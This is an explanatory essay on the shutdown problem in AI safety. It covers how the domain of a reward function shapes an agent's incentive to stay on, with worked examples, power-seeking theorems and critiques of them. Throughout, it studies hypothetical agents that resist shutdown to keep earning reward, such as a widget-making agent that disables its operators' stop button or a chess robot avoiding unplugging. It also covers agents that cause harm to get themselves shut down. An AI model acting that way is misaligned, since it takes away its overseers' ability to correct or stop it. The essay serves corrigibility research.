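# How the domain of a reward function shapes an agent's incentives around shutdown

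## Rewards, utilities and the shutdown problem

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the largest total of numbers called rewards. A reward function assigns those numbers, and its domain is the set of things it assigns them to. Designers can choose a function that scores the state of the world, the agent's action, a whole course of events, or only the final result. This choice matters for safety because pursuing reward may give an agent a reason to keep people from switching it off, and whether it does depends partly on what the function scores.

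"Agent" here means any system that chooses actions, from a chess program to a robot. Saying that an agent "wants" or "prefers" something doesn't imply that it has an inner life. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) uses such words as shorthand, so the game-playing program MuZero can be said to want to checkmate its opponent because it acts as if it does.

### Markov decision processes

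The standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by five elements: a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. At each time step, the environment is in some state, which is a full description of the environment at that moment, and the agent picks an action. The transition probabilities give the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. The agent also receives a reward, which is always a single number. A policy specifies the action the agent takes in each state, or the probability that it takes each action.

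"Markov" means that, given the present state and action, what comes next does not depend on earlier history. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, treat this as a requirement that the state contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

Their example is an office robot that collects empty cans. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. If the battery runs flat, the robot shuts down until someone rescues and recharges it, which gives a reward of −3. The designers chose that number. If they had chosen 0, the robot would never have a reason to recharge, because running flat would leave it as well off as a trip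 to the charger, with a full battery and no cans.

The agent maximises its expected return, which is the expected sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that arrives k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^(k−1), where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps ahead counts as 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent myopic.

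Some tasks, such as a game of chess, end in what Sutton and Barto call a terminal state. To keep the mathematics uniform, they treat ending as entry into a state that leads only to itself and yields zero reward. Shutdown can be modelled the same way, since a switched-off agent cannot leave its state and, under the usual convention, receives no reward there. The zero is harmless for a finished game, but applying it to shutdown is a substantive decision about what being off is worth, even if nobody made it deliberately.

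Some changes of domain leave behaviour unchanged. Ding writes the reward function both over transitions (the state, action and next state together) and over state-action pairs, and treats the two forms as interchangeable. They are interchangeable for an agent that maximises expected return, because averaging the transition rewards over the possible next states gives a reward for each state-action pair without changing any policy's expected return.

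### Expected utility

Decision theory covers much of the same ground without time steps or a reward signal. It starts from outcomes, the results that an agent ranks, and from lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers weighted by probability:

EU = p₁ × u(outcome 1) + p₂ × u(outcome 2) + …

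The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes the umbrella. The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as their order. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes rank in the same order, but taking the umbrella gives 4 and leaving it gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home.

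The usual argument that preferences should follow this rule is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out from four axioms. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third option into two lotteries, in the same proportion, never reverses their ranking. An agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents it as maximising expected utility. The function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so multiplying every utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves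 the preferences it represents unchanged.

Trajectories connect the two vocabularies. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start until someone shuts the agent down or the run ends, and each policy produces a lottery over trajectories. If the utility of a trajectory is its return, then an agent that maximises expected return also maximises expected utility. Thornley combines the two vocabularies, taking states and actions from the Markov decision process but giving the agent preferences over lotteries instead of a reward function, because he is modelling an agent after training. Decision theorists often use "state" for a possibility the agent can't rule out, such as rain. Below, it always means the state of the environment at one time step, and "outcome" means the final state unless a wider meaning is given.

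### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the shutdown problem as a small test case for the larger problem of building corrigible agents, which tolerate or assist outside correction. A corrigible agent lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures (or at least report them), and preserves the programmers' control as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Shutdown is a good place to start because it is the crudest form of correction.

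In their model the agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another that favours shutting down. They need to combine the two into a single function that meets five demands:

1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
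2. It gives no reason to prevent the press.
3. It gives no reason to press the button or otherwise bring the press about.
4. It gives a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as these obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises the utility function for normal work.

The third demand is needed because an agent that wants to be shut down can be dangerous. Soares and colleagues point out that if such an agent cannot reach the button itself, it may do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

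Thornley gives a shorter definition, now the more common one, which leaves out the demand about subagents. The shutdown problem is to design agents that (1) shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, (2) do not try to prevent or cause the press, and (3) otherwise pursue goals competently. The third condition is the main source of difficulty, because a machine that does nothing meets the other two. It also matters in practice, because if the only agents that people can reliably shut down are useless, developers may build useful agents that people cannot shut down.

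The definition of the shutdown problem is still in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the button with any request to shut down, limits the problem to stated circumstances, and drops the ban on causing shutdown. He reasons that an agent whose own actions are heading for catastrophe may do well to encourage people to stop it. That seems right, but dropping the ban brings back the case that worried Soares and colleagues, in which an agent does damage to get itself shut down. An agent that is free to seek shutdown needs some other reason not to do this.

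The classic example of why a machine would resist shutdown is a chess robot. In Omohundro's *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot's utility function rewards only winning games against good players. An unplugged robot plays no games, so a future in which it is unplugged has very low utility, and maximising expected utility produces the subgoal of not being unplugged. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says his nine-year-old nephew easily follows this logic, though some of his lecture audiences objected furiously. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Shutdown problem*, says that even a goal as mild as bringing someone coffee implies avoiding shutdown. Thornley quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which makes the same point.

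The robot stays on as a means to something else, just as a walker carries an umbrella to keep dry. This is called an instrumental incentive, which is a reason to do something that earns no reward itself but helps to gain reward. The argument doesn't depend on fear of death or any evolved instinct.

The argument requires that the agent's later actions add to its score and that shutdown cut them off. Some available action must also make shutdown less likely and gain more score than it loses, and the agent must be able to work this out. MuZero does not meet the last two conditions. It has no means of preventing shutdown and does not know that shutdown is possible, so whether it stays on depends only on the people who run it.

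Where those facts do hold, Soares and colleagues expect almost any utility function to give an agent an incentive to resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that an agent may have many goals at once, and some of them, such as respect for human preferences, could count against resisting. Knowing that staying on serves one goal is not enough to show that it serves them all together, unless we also know the other goals and how much each weighs. This is a fair objection to predictions about agents whose goals are unknown. The argument still holds for an agent whose scoring rule is given, because the incentive can be calculated from that rule.

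### The widget example

Suppose an agent makes widgets in a small factory. Its reward function assigns 1 to each widget, and its operators have a button that stops it. In step 1 the agent can either leave the button alone (Leave) or interfere with it so that it usually fails (Disable). The operators stop the agent with probability 0.4 after Leave and 0.1 after Disable. If they stop it, it makes nothing. Otherwise it works for two more steps and makes 2 widgets after Leave, but an average of 1.8 after Disable, because disabling the button uses up material.

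| Action in step 1 | What follows | Probability | Widgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | Operators stop the agent | 0.4 | 0 |
| Leave | Agent runs on for two steps | 0.6 | 2 |
| Disable | Operators stop the agent | 0.1 | 0 |
| Disable | Agent runs on for two steps | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Each action is therefore a lottery, and the expected reward of each is:

- Leave: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.2
- Disable: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62

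The agent disables the button. It gives up 0.2 widgets in every run that continues but raises the chance of continuing from 0.6 to 0.9.

The table gives no reward for being switched on. If continuing to run produced no widgets after either action, both lotteries would be worth 0 and the agent would have no reason to interfere with the button. But because running does produce widgets, the agent would give up much more than 0.2 widgets to weaken the button. Disable has the higher expected value until the output that follows it drops to 1.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.33 widgets, so the agent would sacrifice up to a third of its production. If the widgets come at an even rate over the two steps, discounting does not change the ranking, because any discount factor above 0 shrinks both totals in the same proportion.

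The example is an instance of a theorem proved by Soares and colleagues. If an action costs the agent something in its normal work but makes a press of the button less likely, the agent prefers that action whenever the utility of shutting down is below a certain threshold. With the widget numbers, the threshold is 1.8 − (0.6 × 0.2) ÷ 0.3 = 1.4, where 0.6 is the chance of continuing to run after Leave, 0.2 is the cost of disabling, and 0.3 is how much disabling raises that chance. If the reward counts only widgets, shutting down is worth 0, far below the threshold. Thornley's theorems extend the result to agents that need not maximise expected utility. Utility indifference is a technique meant to remove the incentive by making shutdown worth exactly as much as continuing to run.

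All of this follows from the designers' decision to score widgets. They could keep every action, probability and quantity in the table but score something else, such as whether the agent left the button alone, or the course of the whole run. Which action would the agent then choose in step 1?

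## What each domain can tell apart

Suppose the designers give the agent a reward of 1 for leaving the button alone and nothing for widgets. Leave is then worth 1 and Disable is worth 0, so the agent leaves the button alone. The reward now depends on what the agent does instead of what the factory makes.

A reward function can only encourage or discourage a difference between two runs if it can score them differently, and its domain limits which differences it can score. Write s₁, s₂, …, s_T for the states of a run, a₁, a₂, … for the agent's actions, and o₁, o₂, … for its observations. The main domains are these:

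| Domain | What receives a number | Score of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Final state | How things stand at the end | u(s_T) |
| States | Each state along the way | r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … |
| State-action pairs | Each state with the action taken there | r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … |
| Transitions | Each state, action and next state | r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + r(s₂, a₂, s₃) + … |
| Observation histories | The whole sequence of observations | u(o₁, o₂, …, o_T) |
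| Action-observation histories | The whole sequence of observations and actions | u(o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_T) |

As before, the only action in the last state is to do nothing, which leads back to the same state. The sums don't include discounting, which would make the score depend on when something happened as well as whether it happened.

One domain is coarser than another if the second can reproduce every score the first can give. A state reward is a state-action reward that ignores the action, and a state-action reward is a transition reward that ignores the next state. A final-state utility is a state reward that stays at zero until the run ends.

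Each refinement separates runs that the coarser domain must score alike:

- **Final state and states.** In one run the agent disables the button, makes two widgets and then restores the button. In another it makes two widgets and never touches the button. If both runs end in the same state, every final-state utility scores them equally. A state reward can subtract a point for each step in which the button is out of order.
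- **States and state-action pairs.** Suppose an attempt to disable the button can fail and leave everything as it was. A run with a failed attempt then passes through the same states as a run with no attempt. No state reward can penalise the attempt, but a state-action reward can.
- **State-action pairs and transitions.** A conveyor carries the agent between benches A, B and C. The agent's only action is "move on", and chance decides which bench comes next. The runs A-B-C-A and A-C-B-A contain the same state-action pairs, so their totals are equal. A transition reward can pay for reaching B directly from A, which happens only in the first run.
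- **Transitions and observation histories.** The runs A-B-A-C-A and A-C-A-B-A contain the same four moves in a different order, so every transition reward gives them the same total. A utility over observation histories can require B before C, as a factory might if inspection happens at B and packing at C.
- **Observation histories and action-observation histories.** An agent that fails to disable the button sees exactly what it would have seen if it had never tried. Only a function that includes actions can score the two runs differently.

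The failed attempt shows that the domains can't all be ranked from coarsest to finest. If the agent observes the whole state, observation histories are finer than states, but neither finer nor coarser than state-action pairs. Action-observation histories distinguish the runs in every pair listed. If the agent observes only part of the state, any function of its history gives the same score to runs that differ only in the hidden part.

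### Rewriting the state

Averaging a transition reward over next states gives a state-action reward that depends on the transition probabilities. If continuing to run after Leave gives a reward of 2 and happens with probability 0.6, the averaged reward for Leave is 1.2. If the operators later become less likely to stop the agent, and it continues to run with probability 0.9, the expected reward for Leave under the original function rises to 1.8, but the averaged reward stays at 1.2. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that designers usually do not know the transition probabilities, so a transition reward may be easier to write down.

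Averaging also preserves only the mean. A step that gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability becomes a step that always gives 1. This matters to an agent that cares about its chance of ending up with very little reward. *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (2016) avoids this by treating each transition as a state, which preserves the whole distribution of total reward.

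The state can record actions in the same way. If the factory's state includes an entry for the agent's last action, the state-action reward of 1 for leaving the button alone becomes a reward for being in a state whose entry is "Leave". *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) calls the choice between these domains "usually a formality" when someone is modelling a task, because extra states can make up for a narrower domain. If the state includes a complete record of the run, even a utility over final states, the coarsest domain in the table, can reward anything that a utility over action-observation histories, the finest, can.

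A domain is therefore always relative to a description of the state, and a claim about how state-based rewards behave is incomplete without that description. The rewriting does not change claims about one particular function. For example, a function that counts widgets does not depend on the new entry, so its agent still disables the button. But the rewriting adds new functions to the class, so claims about all or most state-based rewards may no longer hold, including counts of how many goals favour staying on. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) handles such claims carefully. It defines two environments as equivalent if they have the same optimal actions under every reward function of a given type, with separate definitions for state, state-action and transition rewards, and it keeps the labels of states and actions fixed throughout.

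The added entry is correct by definition, but a real factory would need a camera or a log file to record past actions. An agent rewarded for what the log contains might do better by editing the log. However, a detailed enough description of a real factory already includes some record of past actions, such as scratches on the button's cover.

### What per-step rewards cannot express

Rewards on states, state-action pairs and transitions are called Markov rewards, because they depend only on the current step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests this idea for Markov rewards, using three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories of a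 fixed length. For each, it proves that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can capture.

One of their examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state is the agent's position. The four policies that always go north, always go south, always go east or always go west are acceptable, and every other policy is not. No Markov reward makes exactly those four policies best.

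A smaller example shows why. An agent visits two machines, once each, and turns a dial left or right at each. The task is to set the dials in opposite directions, and the state records only which machine the agent is at. Let the rewards be x_L and x_R at the first machine and y_L and y_R at the second. The two acceptable policies earn x_L + y_R and x_R + y_L. The two unacceptable ones earn x_L + y_L and x_R + y_R. Each pair adds up to x_L + x_R + y_L + y_R, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones. In Abel and colleagues' version, any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two optimal.

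Tasks with no suitable reward function are not rare, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward function. Sets were less likely to have one when their policies were less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know where the agent will operate may therefore be unable to choose a suitable reward function, even if each possible environment has one.

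Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identified exactly what a Markov reward requires. They began with preferences over lotteries of finite action-observation histories. If these satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility u for each history, and the reward for a step can simply be the change it makes:

reward for step t after history h = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

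These changes add up to the utility of the whole history, less that of the empty one. But calculating them may require remembering everything that has happened. For a Markov reward to exist, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same step t in front of two possible continuations. The strength of the agent's preference between them may shrink by a factor γ(t), from 1 down to 0, but the preference may not reverse. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r and discount γ give

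u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The dial task breaks the fifth axiom because the better turn at the second machine is the opposite of the one made at the first. Adding the first dial's position to the state fixes this. Bowling and colleagues report that later work by Abel and others resolved the original example with a richer state of this kind.

The same difficulty can arise when someone combines ordinary goals. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses between work and play at each step. Playing gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and working gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives 3.00 for working forever, 3.20 for playing once and then working forever, and 3.18 for playing twice first. The agent therefore plays at the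 first step and plans to work from then on. At the next step it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which totals only 1.00. To follow the best plan, it must remember that it has already played, so either the combined reward has to depend on history or the state has to expand to include that history.

Another solution is to use more than one number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards with several dimensions can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. With the dials, for instance, the designer could count left turns and right turns separately and require at least one of each. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra power requires violating at least one of their axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes, however, that a single number can encode only goals under which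 any two results are comparable, so it cannot encode a goal under which two results are not equally good but neither is better.

No domain in the table can distinguish policies that differ only in situations that never arise. Suppose two policies differ only in that one would obey a press of the shutdown button and the other would ignore it. If the operators never press the button, both policies produce the same histories, so no function of those histories can favour the obedient one. Abel and colleagues give an abstract example, with two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude preferences between such policies by assumption, since they take a goal to concern only what happens. That definition is reasonable, but people who want a corrigible agent do care what it would do if they pressed the button. To make a reward depend on that, they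 have to press it sometimes, or at least make a press possible.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Whole histories have the opposite problem, because any behavior maximizes some utility function over them. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) describes a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive mushroom and pays a cent to swap it for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. The diner ends up with the original slice and one cent less, which is worse than never swapping by any standard that counts only pizza and money.

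Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, retells the story with a customer who keeps repeating the same cycle of swaps and pays for each one. He then supposes that the customer doesn't care about pizza and enjoys making the waiter run to the kitchen, so the payments buy cheap entertainment. The same behaviour is a mistake if the customer's preferences concern the final state, but skilful if they concern the course of the evening.

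The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that an agent with preferences over whole histories can behave in any way and still be maximising utility. For any policy that always picks a definite action, we can construct a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which the agent follows the policy throughout and 0 to all others. Following the policy then guarantees a utility of 1, the maximum. In the widget example, one such function makes Leave worth 1 and Disable worth 0, and another does the reverse. Agents maximising either function satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so we can't infer anything about whether an agent will disable the button from the fact that it satisfies them.

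The function has to score the history as a whole. If the agent instead earns 1 for each step in which it follows the policy, it can gain by disabling the button. Say the policy is to leave the button alone in step 1 and then make widgets for n steps, whatever happened earlier. Leave earns 1 + 0.6n on average, while Disable loses the first point but earns 0.9n on average. With two working steps, as in the widget example, Leave earns more (2.2 against 1.8), but with four, Disable does (3.6 against 3.4), because staying on gives the agent more chances to be rewarded for following the policy.

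To predict incentives, then, one must restrict the domain or say which functions within it are likely, as Omohundro did when he gave his chess robot a utility function that rewards only wins. Grace (2021) argues against Shah's conclusion in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A common reply to Shah is that training usually grades results, which selects against agents that waste resources going in circles. This is plausible, and Byrnes too sees very good reasons to expect powerful future systems to act on preferences about the distant future. But the reply is a claim about which functions training is likely to produce, so it supplies the restriction that Shah said was missing. It also needs evidence about how developers train their agents, which theorems about rational preference cannot provide.

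## How many goals favour staying on

Even without knowing an agent's goal, we can ask what share of the goals in a given domain would give it a reason to stay on. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, the share is at least half for rewards on states. Turner later compared several domains and found that the share depends heavily on the domain. It is close to 1 for utilities over observation histories and more moderate for rewards on states. For utilities over action-observation histories it is one half, which means no tendency either way.

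### Shuffling the rewards

There are infinitely many reward functions, so "most" needs a definition. Turner and colleagues take one function and reassign its rewards to the states in every possible order. They call the set of functions this produces an orbit. They say that most reward functions favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many functions favour the first option as favour the second.

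Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the count with a simplified version of Pac-Man, the arcade game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. The game has three possible endings. Either a ghost kills Pac-Man immediately, or he survives and eats a cherry, or he survives and eats an apple. If the endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible functions:

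| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six functions favour survival. Any three different numbers give the same result, because each ending gets the highest number equally often and two of the three endings require Pac-Man to survive.

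The theorem about shutdown concerns an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an endless run. Rewards collected along the way don't affect that average, so only where the agent settles matters. Shutdown is a state that leads only to itself, while an agent that is still on may be able to reach many other states and remain in one of them. If it can reach m such states, shutdown can be the best result only when its reward is the highest of all m + 1 states. With no ties, that happens in at most 1/(m + 1) of the functions in each orbit, so at least m/(m + 1) of them favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply the theorem to the full game of Pac-Man without its usual score. Thousands of end states are out of reach once the nearest ghost has caught the player, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost.

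They regard staying on as a way of seeking power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, E is an average over possible reward functions, and V(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted total reward the agent can get from state s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for being in s, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. The off state then has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state in which the agent can stay or move permanently to a neighbouring state has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers.

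The theorem requires a finite environment, an agent that sees the whole state and follows an optimal policy, and a reward that depends only on the state. Shutdown must also cut the agent off from states where it could otherwise have settled, and the agent must give weight to rewards in the distant future. With a discount factor of 0, it compares only the states one step ahead, so if staying on and shutting down lead to one state each, as many reward functions favour shutting down as staying on. A second result from Turner and colleagues holds for every discount factor, but it requires exact symmetries that they describe as hard to satisfy.

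The widget example shows why the count depends on the agent having choices. Suppose the final state records only whether the agent is off, which has utility x, or running, which has utility y. Leave is worth 0.4x + 0.6y and Disable is worth 0.1x + 0.9y, so the advantage of Disable is 0.3 × (y − x). This is positive for half of the shuffles of the two utilities, so there is no tendency to disable the button. If a running agent can choose between making red and blue widgets, and the final state records the colour, the advantage of Disable becomes 0.3 × (the higher of the two colours' utilities − x), which is positive for two thirds of shuffles. With m colours, it is positive for m/(m + 1) of them.

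### Live or die

A small decision tree is enough to compare the domains. An agent first chooses to live or die, then chooses 0 or 1 twice. If it is alive, each digit it chooses appears on its screen. If it is dead, it still makes both choices, but they have no effect and the screen stays blank.

| What the goal scores | Possibilities if it lives | Possibilities if it dies | Share of goals that favour living |
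|---|---|---|---|
| Observation history | 00, 01, 10, 11 | two blanks | 4/5 |
| Final observation | 0, 1 | blank | 2/3 |
| Action-observation history | 00, 01, 10, 11, shown on the screen | 00, 01, 10, 11, with a blank screen | 1/2 |

As before, the shares come from assigning the same utilities in every possible order. Five different utilities can go to the five observation histories in 120 orders. In 24 of these, the highest utility goes to the history of two blanks. In the other 96, or four fifths, the agent does best by staying on. With final observations, the highest of three utilities goes to one of the two digits in four of the six orders. With action-observation histories, the agent stays on in four of the eight histories, so the highest utility goes to one of those four in half of the orders.

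The fraction of goals that favour staying on is also 2/3 here for ordinary state-based rewards, which score every step, if the state is whatever the screen shows. An agent that stays on writes the digit with the higher reward at both steps, so it earns more than one that is shut down unless the blank screen has the highest reward of the three states.

If the agent acts T times after its first choice, there are 2^T observation histories for a living agent and still only one for a dead one. The shares of goals that favour living are then:

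- **Observation histories:** 2^T/(2^T + 1)
- **Final observation:** 2/3
- **Action-observation histories:** 2^T/(2^T + 2^T) = 1/2

With T = 10, the share for observation histories is already 1,024/1,025, while the shares for state-based reward and action-observation histories are unchanged. This matches Turner's description of a strong tendency to stay alive for observation histories, a moderate one for state-based reward and none for action-observation histories.

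Turner's own example is a black-and-white screen on which the agent flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel in step 1, it dies and its later actions change nothing. On a four-pixel screen, an agent that flips a different pixel first can produce 4^49 observation histories, or about 3 × 10^29, while an agent that dies can produce only one. For rewards on states, Turner counts 16 possible final images for a living agent and concludes that 16/17 of the shuffled functions favour living. The correct figure is 8/9, because each step flips exactly one pixel, so the number of black pixels alternates between odd and even and only eight of the 16 images can appear at the last step. The correction doesn't change how the domains rank by the share of functions that favour living.

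These shares depend on what the observations and states record. If the screen keeps every digit the agent has written, the final observation contains the observation history, and the middle share rises to 2^T/(2^T + 1). If the screen shows which key the agent pressed even when it is dead, observation histories contain the actions, and the share for observation histories falls to 1/2.

### Random twitching

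Turner calls the behaviour of an agent with a random goal over action-observation histories "random twitching". In the tree, each of the eight histories is equally likely to be the best, and the agent carries out that one. Behaviour therefore follows no pattern across goals. For example, one agent lives and writes 01, while another dies and presses 1 twice.

Each agent still has a favourite history and a reason to protect it. If the utilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the best living history and the best dead one differ by 8/45 on average, or about 0.18, and an agent would sacrifice up to that much utility to get the one it prefers. Half of the agents would therefore give up utility to prevent shutdown, and the other half would do so to bring it about. Both kinds fail the shutdown problem, which requires an agent that does neither. The share of one half describes the population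 of goals and doesn't measure how strongly any one agent prefers to stay on or be shut down.

The even count also assumes that the agent keeps choosing actions after shutdown. If it can only do nothing once it is off, then one action-observation history follows shutdown and four follow staying on, so 4/5 of goals again favour staying on. That seems a more natural way to describe a machine without power. Turner's result is correct for the environment he describes, but adding actions to the domain removes the tendency only if the agent has as many possible action sequences when it is off as when it is on.

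### A chess engine with random goals

The counting effect appears in working programs too. A chess engine looks a certain number of moves ahead, scores each position it reaches, and picks its move assuming the opponent will make the most harmful replies. Beal and Smith (1994) replaced the scores with random numbers. The engine played at random when it looked one move ahead, but its play became rapidly stronger as it looked further ahead.

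Levene and Fenner, in *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees*, analysed this result in terms of mobility, the number of moves open to a player. An engine that looks two moves ahead values each of its moves at the lowest of the random scores that the opponent's replies lead to. If one move allows a single reply and another allows three, the engine prefers the first unless its only score is the lowest of the four, which has probability 1/4. The engine therefore tends to restrict its opponent. When it looks one move further, it can choose the highest score among its own next moves, so it also tends to favour positions that give it more moves. Both habits are useful in real chess, although the scores have nothing to do with winning.

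This is good evidence that searching ahead for a random goal produces option-seeking behaviour. However, Beal and Smith deliberately made the goals random, and developers of real systems don't choose goals that way.

### From shares of goals to predictions

Turner (2022) argued from the theorems in his doctoral thesis that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, since most goals conflict with ours. The theorems alone don't establish this, because a share of goals can be read as a probability only if each goal in the orbit is equally likely to be the agent's. Turner and colleagues had noted that some shuffles may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they replied that good functions may still be hard to specify.

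Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent maximises the values it has, so what it would do if those values were reassigned among its options tells us little about its behaviour. He imagines someone who can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the ways of shuffling those numbers make a crime the best option. This doesn't show that the person was lucky to turn out decent, because upbringing and moral learning don't assign values at random. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the share of shuffles that favour crime without making the person any more dangerous.

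An earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), similarly objects that designers have almost no part in the model. We want to know what will happen given the choices designers are likely to make. If the theorem assumes nothing about those choices, it can show at most that designers need to use some judgement.

These objections show that the shares shouldn't be read as forecasts. They don't show that training will produce agents that accept shutdown, and Thorstad's confidence that a capable agent would learn to prefer shutdown to harming people also needs evidence. The tree suggests that the size of the share is a poor guide to how hard the designer's task is. With T = 50, goals over observation histories that favour living outnumber those that favour dying by more than 10^15 to 1, yet "see as many blanks as possible" is a short, clear goal that favours dying,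 though not a useful one.

Thorstad also shows how easily the count can change. He replaces the single off state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and every state in it is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could easily remove the threat by telling the agent about Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would value all these states alike because they are so similar, but then the number of states no longer matters, and we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

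I find no way around this dilemma for the counting argument, which needs an independent reason to treat some states as different and others as the same. But an agent known to want widgets still has a reason to avoid both Dreamland and shutdown, however many states each contains, because it would make no widgets in either.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. He assigns a random value to each way the world could be. These values are independent and symmetrically distributed around the same average. In a one-off decision, the agent is then exactly as likely to prefer the first of any two options as the second, whether the options involve survival, resources or anything else.

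The result is compatible with the tree. Any two complete observation histories are equally likely to be the better one, but four of the five begin with living. Gallow finds the same effect when decisions come in sequence. Suppose an agent can take today's prize and end the game, or wait for tomorrow's. With five prizes whose values follow the same distribution, today's is the best only one time in five, so the agent waits the other four times. Gallow's agent can also care about its own choices, so its domain includes actions. The tendency to keep options open survives in that domain because taking a prize ends the agent's choices, whereas death in Turner's example does not end them.

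But an agent can prefer more choices without preferring survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires will usually play, because most possible plans begin with playing. Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance, since averaging over many possible results tends to cancel out the very good and the very bad. This bias could favour shutdown, because the future may be easier to predict without a novel and disruptive agent in it.

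*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with its own model of a random agent. It finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but suggests that the claim may be of limited use for predicting what an agent will do, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals.

### Simpler goals and other ways of choosing

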